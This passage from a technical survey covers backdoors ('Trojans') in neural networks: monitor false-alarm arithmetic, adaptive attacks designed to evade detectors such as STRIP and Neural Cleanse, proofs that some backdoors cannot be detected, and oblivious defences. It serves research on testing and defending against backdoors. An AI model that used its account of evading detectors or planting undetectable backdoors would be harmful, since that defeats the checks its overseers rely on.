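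Comparing two chips also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Adding a third allows a majority vote, or the operator can repeat the calculation more slowly on an ordinary processor. If the Trojan is in the model's weights, all the chips will output the same wrong label.

### What to do with 172,000 alarms a day

A monitor that checks every picture needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. The CIFAR-10 accelerator that Ahmed and colleagues used handles 1,995 images a second, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the number of false alarms per day is

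$$1{,}995 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.001 \approx 172{,}000$$

or two every second. If a Trojan acted ten times a day and the monitor caught it every time, about one alarm in 17,000 would be real. The setting that Meyers used for unfamiliar pictures rejects 5% of the familiar ones, which at this speed would produce 8.6 million false alarms a day.

The operator could reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter, but the detector would then miss more Trojans. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a false-alarm rate of one in 172 million. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three days of Trojan-free operation without an alarm.

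The operator can also wait for several alarms close together before reacting. Suppose the monitor has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the operator divides the pictures into groups of 11 and reacts only if at least three in a group raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent, this reduces false reactions from 172,000 a day to two or three. But they may not be independent, since one strange scene can cause alarms in many consecutive video frames. The rule also misses a Trojan that acts on one picture and then stops.

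A fast but unreliable monitor is more useful for selecting pictures to check again. An ordinary processor can easily run the same model on two pictures a second and compare the answers, so a person needs to review only the disagreements. The operator gets most of the benefit of a second chip for about a thousandth of the computing work, but still misses any Trojan activity that the monitor doesn't flag.

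A car may not have time to wait for the second answer. At 30 pictures a second, the same monitor would raise almost two false alarms a minute. The car can ignore a suspect picture and use the next one, which arrives a thirtieth of a second later. If a sticker keeps setting off the Trojan, the alarms will continue and the car will need a safe response, such as slowing down.

When the two answers disagree, the operator should save the picture, the weights' fingerprint and the chip's serial number, then run the picture again on the same chip and on others. If one chip repeatedly gets it wrong and the rest get it right, the cause is probably a Trojan or a permanent fault. The operator should then take that chip out of service and keep it for examination. An error that doesn't return may come from a temporary fault or from a Trojan that counts classifications. The operator can test for such a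 Trojan by running a long series of pictures through the chip without resetting it and checking whether errors occur at regular intervals.

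## Testing defences against an attacker who knows them

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on Trojans designed without those defences in mind. A real attacker can read the published papers, download the detectors and test a Trojan against them before releasing it. To find out whether a defence would work in practice, a tester therefore has to act as an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the Trojan to defeat it.

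### How to run the test

The tester starts by writing down what the attacker knows and controls. For the road-sign classifier, the tester might write that the attacker can add up to 1% of the training pictures and knows the network's architecture and the defence's code, but can't change the training program or see the defender's verified pictures. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the defence method. The defender should rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as the random numbers that decide which pictures go to a second chip for checking.

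Next, the tester looks for the Trojan that does best against this particular defence. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the statement allows, the number of interest for a defence $D$ is

$$R(D) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \text{ASR}(D, a)$$

where $\text{ASR}(D,a)$ is the success rate that attack $a$ still has with the defence in place. An average over several attacks is much less useful, because a real attacker will choose the one that works.

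A tester can't try every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, so the highest rate found is only a lower limit on $R(D)$. If every attempt fails, the defence may be strong or the search may have been poor. Running the same attack without the defence helps to show which. Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack on adversarial training mostly failed even on undefended networks, so it was a weak test. Grond was a better one because it worked well on undefended networks.

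The tester then reports attack success, clean accuracy and false alarms, all measured at the same setting. This table uses invented figures to show why. The classifier is 92% accurate without the defence, which rejects suspicious pictures. A rejected picture counts as a wrong answer in the clean accuracy figures.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Clean pictures rejected | Clean accuracy |
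|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, fixed | 97% | 2% | 1% | 91% |
| Flower, fixed | 95% | 3% | 1% | 91% |
| Faint overlay, fixed | 98% | 5% | 1% | 91% |
| Optimised against the defence | 88% | 81% | 1% | 91% |
| Same attack, stricter rejection | 88% | 5% | 34% | 61% |

A paper that stopped after the first three rows would report an average attack success rate of 3.3% and almost no loss of accuracy. The attacker in the fourth row accepts a success rate seven to ten percentage points lower on an undefended network in order to get past the defence four times out of five. In the last row, the defender has lowered the threshold until the attack success rate is back to 5%, but the defence now rejects a third of ordinary road signs. Someone who published only the attack success rate could claim that the defence withstands adaptive attacks.

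Finally, the tester repeats these tests with other datasets, architectures and proportions of poisoned data, and on models with no Trojan. The tester runs each setting several times, because two training runs on the same data can give quite different results.

### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an early open platform for comparisons of this kind. By 2022 it contained eight attacks and 14 defences for image classifiers. The TrojAI programme had far more models, and its hidden test sets kept teams from tuning their detectors to the answers, but its Trojans were fixed in advance. Pang and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to change the attack also.

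The next table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. The simple attack is the patch Trojan of Gu and colleagues. The optimised attack adjusts the trigger and the model together. The last column gives the accuracy of a Trojan-free model after each defence, and the other figures are the attacks' success rates after the same defence.

| Defence | Simple attack | Optimised attack | Clean accuracy |
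|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Averaging over noisy copies of the input | 92.8% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 10.4% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.3% | 84.3% |

Fine-pruning worked against the simple attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but mostly failed against the optimised attack because that Trojan doesn't depend on a few rarely used neurons. Testing only the simple attack would therefore make fine-pruning look like the best choice. Adversarial retraining worked against both attacks but lowered accuracy by 11 points. Neural Cleanse was also weaker against the optimised attack. On average, it gave the simple Trojan's target label an outlier score of 3.08, well above the usual cut-off of 2, but gave the optimised Trojan's label only 1.66.

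Pang and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can evade most individual defences. They also complained that researchers usually tested new defences against attackers who did not adapt.

### What 183 papers left out

Five years later, that complaint still applied to many papers. For *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on defences against model Trojans, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and recorded how each paper had tested its defence.

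About 58% of the defences had faced some kind of adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. *SoK* states in its introduction that researchers "almost never" test against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Both could be roughly right if many of the adaptive tests were weak, but the count doesn't measure their strength.

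Other omissions are clearer:

- About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 labels.
- Fewer than half the papers reported clean accuracy: about 48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no Trojan.
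- The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021.

A buyer who reads such a paper often can't fill in the invented table above, even for fixed attacks.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing. They tested 15 defences (the abstract gives 16) on three datasets and four architectures, with five attacks and several shares of poisoned data. They used each defence's default settings throughout. Here are some of their averages for CIFAR-100:

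| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 82.4% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | After training | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| MetaSift | Before training | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
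| AIBD | After training | 3.6% | 0.0% | 23.1% |

AIBD had the lowest attack success rate at the lowest poisoning level, but it did so by leaving a network that was right less than 4% of the time. BadExpert kept accuracy high but gave little protection. PDB and Neural Attention Distillation offered the best compromise between accuracy and protection on this dataset.

On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift worked, though it had been nearly useless on CIFAR-100. It kept accuracy between about 66% and 80% and held attack success to 1% or less. PDB did not finish running, and Neural Attention Distillation ruined clean accuracy. A buyer therefore can't assume that the best defence on one dataset will even be usable on another.

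Results also varied by chance when Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, with the simple patch Trojan in 0.5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. Clean accuracy stayed steady for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck.

They also tested three detectors on ten models with Trojans in each setting. The detectors often found the simple patch but missed Narcissus, a clean-label Trojan. With only ten models, a detector that caught them all could have a true detection rate as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

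Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. Using those settings is still reasonable, because a buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no good way to tune a defence. More seriously, none of the five attacks was adapted to the defences. The experiments show that the defences are fragile when ordinary conditions change, and an attacker who prepared for the defences could only do better.

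They recommend that future papers include an adaptive attacker in every evaluation, repeat their runs, and put equal effort into tuning the new defence and the competing ones. They also want a public list of baseline results, so that each group doesn't have to repeat months of computing for the same comparisons.

### A detector built for adaptive attacks

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector specifically for Trojans designed to look normal inside the network. The detector follows one input at a time through the layers.

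Suppose the network labels a picture "speed limit". At each layer, the detector sorts a set of clean reference pictures by how similar their activations are to those of the new picture. It then notes the position $K_l$ of the first real speed-limit sign in that list. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, the positions in four layers might be 2, 1, 1 and 1. A stop sign with a trigger starts out among the stop signs and moves over later, so its positions might be 40, 35, 12 and 1. Adding up the changes gives

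$$\sum_{l} |K_{l+1} - K_l|$$

which is 1 for the ordinary sign and 5 + 23 + 11 = 39 for the one with the trigger.

The group's earlier detector, TED, compared these sequences with those of clean pictures from all classes together. This made the range of normal behaviour so broad that adaptive attacks could stay inside it. TED-LaST uses a separate range for each label and gives more weight to the layers where the network separates the classes most clearly.

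Mo and colleagues tested it on attacks that weaken the network's association between trigger and label, so that triggered pictures resemble clean ones internally. They measured precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of triggered pictures caught), and combined them in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

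The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10. SCAn had no score on the adaptive attacks because none of its alarms was real.

| Detector | Fixed square trigger | Adaptive overlay | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 97.3% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| SCAn | 86.5% | – | – |
| TeCo | 29.1% | 64.6% | 2.5% |
| TED | 93.1% | 69.4% | 79.3% |
| TED-LaST | 98.0% | 93.7% | 92.9% |

Real results for STRIP follow the pattern in the invented table. It caught about 99% of the pictures with the fixed square, but only about 4% and 1% of those from the two adaptive attacks. Even its success on fixed triggers depends on the set-up. Pang and colleagues allowed the same 5% rate of false alarms on clean pictures, but in their tests STRIP caught only 7% of pictures with a simple patch.

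TED-LaST performed much better. Mo and colleagues also combined several evasion methods in one Trojan, and in some versions made the same trigger lead to different labels. The lowest F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 85.6%, which means about one in five triggered pictures went undetected. Combining methods also made some of the Trojans less reliable. They worked only 70% to 84% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with almost 100% for the fixed square.

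The detector needs clean, correctly labelled reference pictures, 200 per class in the main tests, so a classifier for 43 road signs would need 8,600. A 5% false-alarm rate, which Mo and colleagues call acceptable in practice, is far too high for a system that sees many clean pictures. They measured 94% precision on the adaptive overlay using a test set in which half the pictures had the trigger. If one picture in 1,000 had it, only about one alarm in 65 would be real. They tested the detector only on image classifiers.

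Mo and colleagues built their adaptive attacks from known methods for evading earlier detectors. They did not report an attack optimised against TED-LaST itself, with its separate standard for each label and its weighting of layers. Their results are good evidence that TED-LaST withstands adaptive attacks based on those earlier methods, but its $R(D)$ is still unknown under the test set out at the start of this section.

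Hardware Trojan detectors also need to be tested against attackers who know how they work. In 2024, Omidi and colleagues reduced the success rate of a learned power-trace detector to 0%. Adversarial training of the detector helped only against weaker attacks and reduced its accuracy.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Attackers could keep finding ways around each new detector indefinitely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that defenders cannot permanently defeat some Trojans, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

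Let $h$ be a model from an honest training service and $\tilde{h}$ one from a dishonest service that keeps a secret key. With the key, the service can slightly alter any input to get the output it wants. The Trojan is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(h)\text{ raises an alarm}] - \Pr[T(\tilde{h})\text{ raises an alarm}]\big| \approx 0$$

A test that flags 5% of models without the Trojan would then flag about 5% of models with it, which is no better than choosing models at random. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

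The strength of the result depends on what the tester may see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes a black-box tester, who can only send inputs and observe outputs, from a white-box tester, who also gets every weight and the training data.

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
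| White-box | Random Fourier features, a simple method that trains on random transformations of the input | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| White-box | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Sparse PCA is hard |

In the black-box case, the Trojan is triggered only by inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and Trojaned models differ. This severely limits any defence that only queries the model, but an inspector who can read the weights may be able to see the part that checks signatures.

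The two white-box results close that loophole for much simpler models. Continuous Learning With Errors is the problem of telling pure random noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. It is hard if lattice problems are hard, and these also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. It is hard if it is hard to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network. All of these hardness assumptions are unproven.

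The theorem also undermines certificates of robustness. If a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, an attacker who could plant an undetectable Trojan in one of them could give every input an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish the altered network from a perfectly robust one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 theorem doesn't show that the key gives its owner an advantage. In the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the owner's, so the Trojan is hard to find but adds little to what any attacker could do.

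Their own construction does give an advantage, and it works in deep networks whose first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers by a fixed random rule. No test can reliably detect the Trojan, even with unlimited computing power. The remaining chance of telling a Trojaned model from a clean one shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$. Here the key instead lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which others can't do efficiently.

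Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended a proof of undetectability, which assumes that Sparse PCA is computationally hard, to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. They called for defences that don't depend on detecting the Trojan. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the Trojan model with a noisy version of the clean model rather than the original, though they only conjecture that their own Trojan is undetectable.

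### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows only that some Trojans are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that Trojans planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with similar labelled examples can learn any secret trigger condition that an attacker teaches a network through training labels alone. Suppose the attacker uses 500 examples. A defender who has 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training program and learn the condition too. If the condition were too hard to learn this way, the attacker's own training would have failed.

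Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the condition was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples labelled as triggering or not, and a buyer usually has none that trigger the Trojan. The proof also assumes that the attacker's examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the Trojan has to work. It covers reconstructing the trigger condition, and doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect or remove the Trojan. The 2022 limit still applies to attackers who write directly into the weights.

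A customer can also try to prevent the Trojan. In the white-box constructions, the dishonest service uses the right program and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The customer could supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the service ran the agreed program. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the service to choose the training method.

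Adding random noise to every input before classifying it can disrupt a trigger, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the trigger may be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it. Further training is not dependable either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based Trojans can survive it.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

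In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a defence that treats every model as if it had a Trojan. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir.

Their idea comes from a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 25, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three results:

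1. 37 + 60 = 97
2. 25 − 60 = 65 (modulo 100)
3. 97 + 65 = 62 (modulo 100)

If all three answers are right, the random number cancels and leaves the right answer. Each question on its own looks random, so the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 45%, whichever sum the user started with. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

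The attacker chooses which inputs trigger a Trojan's faults, so the faults are not randomly scattered. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore query the model with inputs that each, taken alone, look like a random sample of ordinary data, on which the model is nearly always right. Adding noise to the attacker's picture does not achieve this, because the noisy copies all lie close to that picture and the attacker may have corrupted the model throughout that neighbourhood.

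The method needs only the model's answers and no assumption about who built the model, but it does need one about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the true answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial. For yes-or-no questions, their proof covers a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. In some cases the defender can clean the whole model. In others the defender can only correct the answer for one input at a time, which takes less work.

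They describe the results as preliminary. Recognising a road sign isn't known to be a task of this kind, because nobody knows how to split a photograph of a stop sign into random street scenes whose labels combine to give "stop sign".
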